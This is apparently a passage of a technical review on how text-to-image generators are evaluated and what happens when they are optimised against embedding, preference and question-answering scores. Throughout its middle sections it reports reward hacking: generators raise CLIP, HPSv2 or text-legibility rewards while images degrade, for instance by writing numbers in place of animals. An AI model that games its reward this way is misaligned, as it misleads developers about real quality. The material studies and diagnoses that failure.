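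A limit on KL divergence is a weaker safeguard when a score's errors are heavy-tailed than when they are normal. For example, if the errors follow a power law, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t, an error above 1,000 normally occurs once in a billion outputs. A generator that made such errors once in every 1,000 outputs would raise its average score by about 1.7 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the scores were normal, the same divergence could raise the average by at most √(2 × 0.013), or about 0.16 standard deviations.

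### Why correlations shrink among selected outputs

A correlation can fall after selection even if nothing has gone wrong with the metric. Statisticians call this range restriction.

In the normal model, f = r × s + e, and e has a variance of 1 − r². Suppose that selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to k. The slope r and the variance of e stay the same. The covariance of score and faithfulness becomes rk², and the variance of faithfulness becomes r²k² + 1 − r². The new correlation is therefore

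r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If an evaluator keeps only the top tenth of outputs by score, k is roughly 0.4. With r = 0.5, the formula then gives a correlation of 0.2/√0.79, or about 0.23, among the outputs kept.

| Outputs kept | Spread of scores | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Among the 0.1% of images with the highest scores, the score is a poor guide to which image is more faithful, yet these images are the most faithful group on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. They prove that, for normal distributions, the correlation between score and goal among the selected outputs goes to zero as selection gets stricter, while the goal keeps rising, provided that the goal varies more than the error.

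A weak correlation among a strong generator's outputs is therefore not enough to show that a metric has broken down. Range restriction may explain part of the drop in the DINO score's correlation with human ratings, from 0.72 for one personalisation method to 0.06 for another. But the restriction would have to be severe, since a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.06 only if the spread of scores shrinks to about a tenth of its original size. Range restriction also can't make a positive correlation negative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that heavy-tailed errors can, if their tail is heavier than the goal's. A clearly negative correlation among the highest-scoring outputs is therefore much stronger evidence of a breakdown than a weak one.

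### Why an accurate score can still be a bad target

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to score how well the robot has followed an instruction. Before training, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85. After training, successes had risen by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer had risen by 10.9 points. Rewarding actual task completion instead raised successes by 13.9 points and hardly changed wrong-drawer failures.

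The AUC of 0.85 was an average over two very different kinds of failure. About 83% of the failures made little progress on any drawer, and Robometer usually scored these lower than successes. The rest were wrong-drawer failures, for which the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. Training replaced the first kind of failure with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

The same thing can happen with a cosine, although Robometer isn't an embedding similarity score. In the earlier toy model of a red cube and a blue sphere, a correct image scores 1.00, one with the colours swapped 0.94, and one with only the red cube 0.65. Suppose a generator starts with 20% correct images, 20% swapped and 60% with the sphere missing. In the ideal case, training that maximises a score with a KL penalty multiplies each image's original probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A higher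 λ means stronger optimisation, and with λ = 10 the shares become 61% correct, 33% swapped and 6% missing.

This score ranks every correct image above every incorrect one, so its AUC is 1. The share of swapped images still rises by 13 percentage points, because they score far above the images they replace. Much stronger optimisation would remove the swapped images in this example, but only because the toy score has no other errors.

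Luo and colleagues infer from this that a type of failure becomes more common if it scores higher than the outputs it competes with. They tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

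A correlation or AUC measured before optimisation doesn't justify using a score as a target, because it describes a particular mix of outputs and optimisation changes that mix. If most failures in the original mix are obvious, the figure can be high even when the score barely detects the failures that training will make more common. An error in one image out of 1,000 hardly affects the figure. Using the score as a target needs separate evidence from outputs that were selected for high scores or produced by a model trained to get them.

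## What has happened when generators were optimised against these scores?

Since 2021, researchers have used embedding scores to steer image generators, to choose among their outputs and to train them. Some of this optimisation improved the images, but the score usually rose by more than the images improved, and in some experiments it kept rising while the images became severely degraded.

Some of the scores in these experiments are raw similarities, and others come from encoders that developers retrained on people's choices between images. The table follows the descriptions in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026).

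| Reward | How it works |
|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | compares image and prompt, with CLIP unchanged |
| BERTScore of a caption | a vision-language model captions the image, and BERTScore compares the caption with the prompt |
| HPS and PickScore | CLIP, retrained on human preferences |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image–text encoder, retrained on human preferences |
| Aesthetic Score | a small network predicts an image's appeal from its CLIP embedding |
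| UnifiedReward | a multimodal model, retrained to score images |

People's preferences depend on beauty as well as prompt match, so a developer who trains on HPS isn't aiming purely at faithfulness.

### Steering by CLIP's gradient

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared two ways of pushing those steps towards the prompt. CLIP guidance calculates how each pixel affects the similarity between image and prompt, then shifts the next step in the direction that raises it:

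shifted mean = μ + s × Σ × gradient of f(x) · g(c)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the model's next step, f(x) is the embedding of the half-finished image, g(c) is the embedding of the prompt, and s sets the strength. Classifier-free guidance doesn't use CLIP. The generator predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

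CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, meaning images that score well because of quirks in the encoder. To test this, they showed people pairs of images and asked which one matched the caption better, or which looked more like a photograph. Each method used the guidance strength that had done best in an earlier round of human comparisons. They reported the results as Elo ratings, as in chess.

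| Method | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

A lead of D points implies a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). On caption match, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 62% of the time, so the CLIP score had ranked the two methods in the wrong order. But CLIP guidance would beat no guidance about 69% of the time. CLIP guidance achieved roughly three-fifths of classifier-free guidance's improvement in caption match and almost none of its improvement in realism.

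The votes don't show whether the images were adversarial. CLIP guidance could instead have raised the scores through CLIP's ordinary blind spots, for example by making the right objects more prominent while getting their colours or positions wrong.

Nichol and colleagues steered the generator with a large CLIP model that they had trained on noisy images, and computed the CLIP score with a smaller public one. Using separate models didn't prevent the wrong ranking. Half of the steering model's training mixture came from the data used to train the public model, and both learned to match images with captions, so they probably shared many errors.

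The same study also tested using CLIP to select images. People compared GLIDE's images with those from DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI generator, and preferred GLIDE's on caption match 83% of the time. When CLIP chose which DALL-E images to use, GLIDE's win rate fell to 71%. With DALL-E on a less random setting, CLIP selection lowered it from 80% to 69%. These drops are equivalent to a gain of 100 to 120 Elo points for DALL-E, not far below the 136 points that CLIP guidance gained over no guidance.

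Selecting images by CLIP score improved how well they matched their captions, which is what CLIP compares, but left realism roughly unchanged. GLIDE's win rate for realism fell from 91% to 89% with one setting and rose from 84% to 87% with the other. This is a good result for a score with so many known faults, and it fits the theory that picking among finished images exploits fewer of the score's errors than following its gradient.

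### Raw similarity as a training reward

Training changes the generator itself, so an error that raises the reward can spread to every image. DDPO, a 2023 method for training diffusion models by reinforcement learning, used a reward in which a vision-language model captioned each image and BERTScore compared the caption with the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture, and the vision-language model captioned the image as if the animals were there. The error came from the vision-language model, but BERTScore couldn't correct it because it compares only the two texts.

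In one run, Ba and colleagues optimised a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for CLIP similarity alone, and the intermediate results show when the side effects began. HP in the table is another score trained on human preferences.

| Change from the original generator | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
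| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the gain in CLIP similarity came before either preference score had changed. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP similarity rose by only another 0.7 percentage points while HP fell by 3.4. A second alignment score, ICT, rose by 6.2% over the whole run, so prompt match may have improved, but ICT and CLIP may also share some errors.

Stopping early avoided most of the damage. At the best checkpoint, on a separate set of prompts, CLIP similarity was 0.355, compared with 0.337 for the original generator. HPS rose by about 2%, and HP, ICT, PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score were almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at CLIP similarity would report a 5% improvement that most of the other scores didn't show. Ba and colleagues had people judge several of their models but not this one, so it isn't known whether its images matched their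 prompts better.

### Rewards trained on human preferences

Some of the clearest failures have come from optimising generators against HPS, even though its encoder was retrained on people's choices, which should make it a safer target. In Ba and colleagues' tests, HPS agreed with people's choices 73% of the time, compared with 60% for CLIP similarity.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on several rewards. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, and training shifted it towards those that scored above the group's average. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, when the colours became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style.

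The table compares the trained models on two tests of prompt match and on two preference scores that none of the training used.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |

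Training a generator on HPSv2 raised its PickScore and ImageReward scores but worsened its results on two tests of prompt match, GenEval and UniGenBench. GenEval tests objects, counts, colours and positions. In UniGenBench, the multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each requirement in a prompt. Its verdict agreed with the majority of five people in 83% of 400 test cases.

Hong and colleagues varied the reward more systematically. They trained the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, another open generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

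- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that is unrelated to the DINO score;
- ORM, a multimodal model that its developers had tuned to judge prompt match;
- HPS and the detector together.

Researchers tracked eight metrics during training. Rewarding HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the detector's score and ORM, and the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Rewarding the detector or ORM instead improved prompt match but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and a measure of image quality. PickScore, UnifiedReward and the question-based metric VQAScore did not rise consistently under any reward.

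Generators trained on each of the four rewards also produced broken shapes, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove these flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed image for the same prompt. They checked which image each reward scored higher.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
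|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

The accuracies count a tie as half right. HPS was not measurably better than guessing, since 202 pairs give it a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 60%. The detector and ORM seem hardly better, but they gave the two images the same score in most pairs, and when the scores differed they were right about three-quarters of the time. In training, a tie would neither reward nor penalise the flaw, whereas HPS would have rewarded it in 94 of the 202 pairs.

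These pairs test structure more than faithfulness, since an image of a bird above a pair of scissors can match its prompt even if the bird has a deformed wing. They show that the structure of a generator's images can get worse while its reward goes up.

Hong and colleagues call the disagreement among metrics a direct sign of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without improving what it is meant to measure. Their other results make this less certain. They had GPT-4o, a multimodal model, grade the trained models' images for realism and consistency with the prompt.

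| Janus-Pro model | Consistency | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, original | 0.242 | 0.355 |
| 1 billion parameters, trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 |
| 7 billion parameters, original | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion parameters, trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 |

Training on HPS made the small model better on both counts, even though the detector's score and ORM had fallen during its training. A decline on another automatic metric therefore does not by itself show that the images got worse. The large model did get worse according to GPT-4o's grades. A likely reason for the difference is that a weak generator makes many gross mistakes, and even a crude reward gives higher scores to images without them. A stronger generator makes fewer, so more of the remaining variation in HPS comes from things like colour.

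### Do several rewards protect against this?

An obvious remedy is to combine rewards, in the hope that the generator can't exploit them all at once. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding CLIP similarity to HPSv2 brought prompt match back to slightly above its original level and reduced the oversaturation, but didn't eliminate it. CLIP similarity helped because it rewarded agreement with the prompt, which HPSv2 training had reduced.

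Hong and colleagues also got better results from combining HPS and the detector than from using either alone. With both rewards, the larger Janus-Pro's consistency grade was 0.478, compared with 0.416 with HPS alone, 0.445 with the detector alone and 0.434 for the original model. The broken shapes remained, as one would expect when neither reward reliably penalises them.

They therefore added ArtifactReward, a reward aimed at that flaw. Its score is the probability that a multimodal model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic search refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger model's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the original 0.547. Consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the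 original 0.434.

Ba and colleagues' results are more discouraging about simply adding scores together. They trained on weighted sums of CLIP, HPS, HP and ICT, trying various weights, and measured the share of images that beat the original generator's on all four scores. With the best weighting, the share was 13.4%, about the same as when training on HP alone (13.7%). It would be 6.25% if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. Average scores can therefore rise even when few images improve on all four.

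They propose setting a separate target for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores among 50 images that the original generator made for it. A multimodal model also checks for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and drops the reward responsible. The rewards dropped were CLIP and HPS. Ten annotators, asked about prompt match and visual appeal, preferred the resulting images to the original generator's 76% of the time and to those from a generator trained on one of the weighted sums 80% of the time. If their preferences were consistent, training on that weighted sum had not improved the generator.

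### Comparisons in place of scores

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse under HPSv2 to a detail of the training method. The method converts each image's reward R into an advantage, which determines how strongly training favours the image:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Images from one prompt often have nearly identical HPSv2 scores, so the standard deviation is tiny and trivial differences become large advantages. For example, four images with scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would have the same advantages if their scores were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

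Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A multimodal model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. FLUX.1-dev trained this way scored 69.46 on UniGenBench and 70.53 on GenEval, higher than when trained with HPSv2, UnifiedReward or the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP, and its images didn't become oversaturated or dark. Reversing a random 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92. The extra comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

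The explanation seems incomplete, though. If the model ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again, so win rates still turn a trivial difference into a full-sized advantage. They do, however, limit the advantage from an extreme score. If the best image in the example had scored 0.400, its advantage would have been 1.73 under the original method but still 1.34 with win rates. An image that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward therefore gains no more than any other top-ranked image.

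Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of win rates from that of the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates, without changing the model that produced them. This greatly reduced the dark drift, which supports their view that the form of the reward matters, but it raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.62 to 64.32. The other five points of Pref-GRPO's advantage came from using a model that compares images directly.

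Another common safeguard is a KL penalty. The training objective in Pref-GRPO includes one, but the HPSv2 run still collapsed. A larger penalty might have delayed the collapse but also slowed improvement. The penalty measures only how far the outputs have moved from their original distribution, so it doesn't distinguish changes that people would welcome from those they wouldn't.

### Can a held-out score give warning?

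A developer can also keep one score out of training and watch for when it stops rising. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*) did this while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 steps on their own reward model. Their held-out "golden" score, PickScore, rose along with the reward, and they saw no obvious reward hacking during those steps. Longer training sometimes added unrequested objects or changed the images' style.

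PickScore is a weak standard for this purpose. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four datasets, it agreed with people's choices 69% of the time, compared with 70% for HPSv2. Both are retrained versions of CLIP. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, PickScore rose while training on HPSv2 made prompt match worse, so a developer relying on PickScore would have had no warning of the decline.

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a held-out score with human votes. Their reward was how accurately a text-recognition program could read the words a prompt asked for, so this is evidence about over-optimisation in general, not about embeddings. They trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, the method that Pref-GRPO modifies, and with their own method, GDRO. People then chose the image that best matched the prompt and the one with the best quality. UnifiedReward, which neither method used in training,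 also rated prompt match.

| Model | Text reward | Chosen for prompt match | Chosen for quality | UnifiedReward, prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 26.7% | 33.1% | 3.257 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% | 3.276 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% | 3.288 |
| Flow-GRPO, longer training | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% | 3.116 |

The model with the highest reward got the fewest votes for both prompt match and quality. It had learned to make the lettering very large and the rest of the scene unnatural. Even legibility improved little with the additional reward, since people called the text accuracy a tie 83% of the time.

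UnifiedReward fell below its original value for the worst model, so it would have detected severe over-optimisation. It missed the milder case, rating the Flow-GRPO model with a reward of 0.87 above all the others, although people chose that model's images much less often than the original generator's. GDRO reached the same reward without losing votes, so the reward level alone doesn't determine the damage. The team also designed GDRO, so an independent comparison would make its advantage more convincing.

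A held-out score is useful only if its errors differ from those of the reward. Changing the size of the encoder did not make the errors different enough in GLIDE, nor did switching to another preference-trained CLIP when HPSv2 was the reward. UniGenBench, which breaks a prompt into separate requirements, detected the loss of prompt match that PickScore and ImageReward did not.

### When matching embeddings improved the images

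The most successful direct optimisation of embeddings compares sets of images. An encoder embeds every image in a real set and a generated set, and the Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of the two sets of vectors:

FD = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and Σᵣ are the mean and covariance for real images, μ_g and Σ_g are the same for generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If brightness averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in real images, and 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in generated ones, the distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses an older image classifier called Inception as the encoder, and lower scores are better.

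FID measures how realistic and varied a set of images is, but it doesn't measure whether each image is faithful to its prompt. If you shuffled the prompts so that an image of a purple dog was paired with a request for a red bus, FID would stay the same.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) trained generators to minimise this distance directly. A reliable estimate needs about 50,000 images, but a computer can calculate gradients for only about 1,000 at a time. The paper's method, FD-loss, therefore keeps running averages of the mean and covariance over recent images and calculates gradients only for the newest batch. This improved one generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas estimating the distance from single batches worsened it to 3.84.

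The best of these generators reached an FID of 0.72, compared with 1.68 for real photographs from the validation set. Both figures measure distance from the same training photographs. The generators had learned to match the training set's statistics, while the validation photographs had not been adjusted to match them. An FID below that of real photographs therefore doesn't mean that the generated images look more real.

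In all three generator families that Yang and colleagues tested, people preferred images from the trained generators to those from the original generators (2,929 votes from 17 participants). But they still preferred real photographs to images from the best trained generator. As with CLIP guidance, optimisation improved the images, but by less than the score indicated.

#### The choice of encoder

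The generators in that vote had trained on Inception and two newer encoders, SigLIP2 and MAE, together. Yang and colleagues also trained one generator on each encoder separately. The last column of the table gives the generated images' Fréchet distance in CLIP's space, divided by that of real validation photographs. None of these generators had trained on CLIP.

| Encoders in training | FID | Relative distance in CLIP's space |
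|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 |

Training on newer encoders made FID worse than before training, but brought the images closer to real ones in CLIP's space. SigLIP2 is related to CLIP, which may explain part of its advantage, though DINOv2 and MAE show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues looked at sample images and judged that the models trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure. Human voters didn't compare models trained on different single encoders, so their votes can't confirm that FID ranked those models wrongly.

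Other evidence shows FID disagreeing with measures of individual images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator. Using more denoising steps raised ImageReward but worsened FID against the COCO photographs. They split the distance into directions in Inception's space and found that two-thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which they associate with simple compositions. The extra steps produced more pictures of a single clear subject, while COCO's scenes are cluttered, so a better image for its prompt could still move the set further from COCO.

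### What separates help from harm?

The strength of optimisation matters in every kind of experiment. Ba and colleagues' generator gained 3.4% in CLIP similarity before the preference scores fell, and HPSv2 training went wrong only after many steps. Yang and colleagues deliberately over-optimised Inception-based scores by multiplying the learning rate by 100. FID was 2.09, still better than the original generator's 3.31, but the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts, and their average relative distance over six encoders rose from 13.7 to 50.7. Comparing whole sets of images, as FID does, therefore does not by itself prevent a score from improving while the images get worse.

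Using several encoders helped. The model trained on three had almost the lowest FID in the table and the lowest distance in CLIP's space. Its images also moved closer to real ones as measured by DINOv2, which it hadn't trained on. Yang and colleagues still believe that some visible flaws are missed by all six encoders they used for evaluation.

The Fréchet distance compares generated images with real ones as sets, so it penalises a generator for overshooting the real average, whereas a single-image score such as HPSv2 can keep rising as colours get brighter. If real images have an average saturation of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a generator that matches both values has a distance of zero. One that pushes every image to 0.9 has a distance of 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from the shift in the average and 0.01 from the lost variety. The distance covers only the averages and covariances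 of features that the encoder captures.

FD-loss also does not reward faithfulness. It pools images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so the loss would stay the same if a generator drew beagles when asked for terriers and vice versa. Yang and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes text prompts, and show images that keep recognisable parts of their prompts. The generator had learned to follow prompts before this training, and the loss did not reward it for continuing to do so. A developer who wants realistic images that match their prompts would need to add a second reward for prompt match, which brings back the problems of scoring one image at a time.

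## Are question-answering metrics and multimodal judges more valid?

Several newer metrics show the image to a vision-language model and ask it questions, such as whether the dog is purple. The model processes the image and the question together, whereas CLIPScore encodes the image and the prompt separately and then compares the two vectors.

### One prompt, four methods

The metric TIFA uses a language model to write questions about a prompt, with expected answers. For the prompt "the purple dog is laying across a flower bed", the questions might be "Is there a dog?", "Is there a flower bed?", "Is the dog purple?" and "Is the dog lying across the flower bed?" A vision-language model then answers each question from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. An image of a brown dog lying across the flower bed scores 3/4.

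DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) makes some questions depend on others. Suppose the generator draws purple flowers and no dog, and the model still answers "yes" to "Is the dog purple?" because so much of the image is purple. TIFA gives this image 2/4. DSG ignores answers about the dog's colour or position if there is no dog, so it gives the image 1/4. VPEval, a related metric, turns the prompt into small programs that can also call specialised tools, such as an object detector for counting.

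VQAScore uses a single question, and the score is the model's probability of answering "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'?")

The score might be 0.95 for a correct image and 0.10 for the one with the brown dog. A low score shows that something is probably wrong but doesn't identify the error.

A multimodal judge follows written criteria, often called a rubric. In *Human Preference-Aligned Concept Customization Benchmark via Decomposed Evaluation*, Ishikawa, Fujii and colleagues have GPT-4o rate an image from 1 to 5 on 18 aspects, including colour, the number of subjects and their actions. They then average the ratings. The brown dog might get 5 for subject type and 1 for colour.

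All four methods can detect errors that barely change the cosine. In the earlier toy model, swapping the colours of the red cube and the blue sphere lowered the cosine far less than leaving out the sphere. With one question for each object and one for each colour, both images score 2/4. Questions can also handle negation. For "a bathroom with no horse", asking "Is there a horse?" with the expected answer "no" penalises an image with a horse, which CLIPScore tends to score higher.

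A list of questions also defines prompt match explicitly, so people can inspect and dispute the definition. But the metric can miss any error that the questions don't cover. For example, none of the four questions about the dog would reveal that it had a fifth leg.

### Agreement with people on prompt match

Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, built the GenAI-Bench benchmark from 1,600 prompts collected from professional designers. Three annotators rated how well generated images matched the prompts, from 1 to 5, and VQAScore agreed with these ratings better than the other metrics did.

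| Metric | Linear correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.193 | 0.135 |
| DSG | 0.325 | 0.231 |
| PickScore | 0.366 | 0.259 |
| VQAScore | 0.460 | 0.371 |

They also tested VQAScore as a way of choosing images. DALL-E 3 and SD-XL each made nine images for each of 800 prompts, and annotators rated them all. Keeping the image with the highest VQAScore out of three to nine raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, two to three times the gain from other scores such as PickScore. Choosing by CLIPScore left the ratings unchanged or lowered them. For image selection, this is better evidence than a correlation because it tests that use directly. However, some of the researchers had helped develop VQAScore, and they acknowledge that it can miss fine visual details.

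Results are similar for the personalised images in DreamBench++. Bartkowiak and colleagues found that agreement with human ratings of prompt following reached an alpha of 0.504 for VQAScore, about 0.3 for CLIP-T and 0.299 for HPSv3, against a human ceiling of 0.563. Some of the gap may come from differences in score scales, which alpha penalises. Model size alone doesn't explain the result, because HPSv3 uses a larger model than VQAScore. HPSv3 was trained on human preferences, so its scores may also reflect qualities other than prompt following.

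#### One question or many?

DSG did worse than VQAScore on GenAI-Bench even though both used the same vision-language model. This suggests that splitting a prompt into questions can lose information, for instance when the language model leaves out a relation.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *GenEval 2* that splitting a prompt into questions helps if the questions cover the whole prompt. They built prompts from templates, so they could write one question for every object, attribute and relation. Their metric, Soft-TIFA, averages a vision-language model's probabilities of the right answers instead of counting answers as right or wrong. When every metric used the same model, the AUC for separating correct images from incorrect ones was 0.916 for TIFA, 0.924 for VQAScore, 0.930 for Soft-TIFA with an arithmetic mean and 0.945 for Soft-TIFA with a geometric mean.

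The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so one low value pulls it down sharply. If the four probabilities for the brown dog are 0.99, 0.98, 0.05 and 0.95, the ordinary average is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.46. The geometric mean suits prompt match better, as Messick's argument about scoring rules implies, but 0.46 is still high for a failed image. People judged 31.0% of images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fully correct, while its average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6, so the score isn't an estimate of the share of correct images.

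Question-answering metrics don't always beat embeddings. In tests on DreamBench++, *RefVNLI* (2025) reports a lower AUC for TIFA than for CLIPScore on prompts about animals, people and objects alike, while VQAScore beat both. In the 12-metric comparison described earlier, no metric was best for every kind of prompt.

### Judging whether it is the same subject

GPT-4o can also compare a generated image with a reference photograph. On DreamBench++, Bartkowiak and colleagues found that its ratings of subject preservation agreed with people's with an alpha of 0.499, slightly above the alpha for their own metric, MaSC, and well above DINO's. GPT-4o's rank correlation was 0.641, while that of GPT-4V, an older judge, was 0.521, slightly below CLIP-I's. On the real photographs, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.986, far above DINO's and just below MaSC's.

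*RefVNLI* introduces a judge that is cheaper to run, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to score how well an image matches the prompt and preserves the subject. The training examples pair a cropped subject from one video frame with another frame showing either the same subject or a different one of the same kind. These pairs teach the model that a dog is still the same dog when its pose or surroundings change. In other examples, part of the subject is repainted and everything else is left unchanged, to train the model to detect small changes of identity.

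The table gives the AUC for subject preservation on DreamBench++, with human ratings converted to yes or no. Two of the judges use GPT-4o with different instructions.

| Metric | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.724 | 0.877 | 0.764 |
| DINO | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, VIEScore instructions | 0.634 | 0.811 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o, DreamBench++ instructions | 0.745 | 0.841 | 0.794 |
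| RefVNLI | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.857 |

DINO beat both GPT-4o judges on animals, and CLIP-I beat both on people. The two GPT-4o judges differed by 11 points on animals, so the instructions matter as well as the model. An evaluator who rewrites a validated judge's prompt therefore needs to validate the judge again.

### A bias towards "yes"

Ross and colleagues point out that TIFA, VPEval and DSG mostly use questions whose expected answer is "yes" or the first option on a list. Vision-language models have tended to give these answers too often, whatever the image shows. A program that always printed "yes" or the first option could get a high score without seeing the image.

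Suppose an image satisfies a share q of the questions, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to a share b of the rest. The score is then q + b(1 − q). If b = 0.3, images that satisfy 60% and 80% of the questions score 0.72 and 0.86. The bias toward "yes" raises both scores and narrows the gap between them, but keeps their order. The order can reverse if b differs between images, for example if the model wrongly answers "yes" more often to ordinary claims than to strange ones such as a purple dog. Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" would reveal the bias.

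In another test, a language model answered the questions without any image and scored only slightly lower than the vision-language model. A high score can therefore come from guessing what is likely, but a model still needs to see the images to tell which of two for the same prompt is better.

The same objection applies to their most striking result, a rank correlation of −0.92 to −0.97 between scores and the number of questions on COCO prompts. They suggest that the question-writing stage alone may be enough to predict the score. But every image for a prompt can get the same questions, so the number of questions can't rank those images. Like the earlier correlations with prompt length, these figures probably compare averages for groups of prompts.

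They explain the pattern by noting that more questions give the model more chances to make a mistake. That is not enough to explain it for a score like TIFA, which is the share of questions answered correctly. If all questions were equally hard, the average would be the same with four questions as with ten. Longer lists probably contain harder questions, or come from prompts that generators follow less well. In the second case, the images really would match their prompts less well. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by giving every generator the same prompts and questions.

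The three metrics also correlated strongly with one another, but this is weak evidence that any of them is valid. Ross and colleagues used the same language model to write the questions for all three and the same vision-language model to answer most of them, so the metrics share a method in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

### What do current models still misread?

Those experiments used models from 2023. Current models are much better, but their remaining mistakes are often visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which included an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). An image judge has to check these same details.

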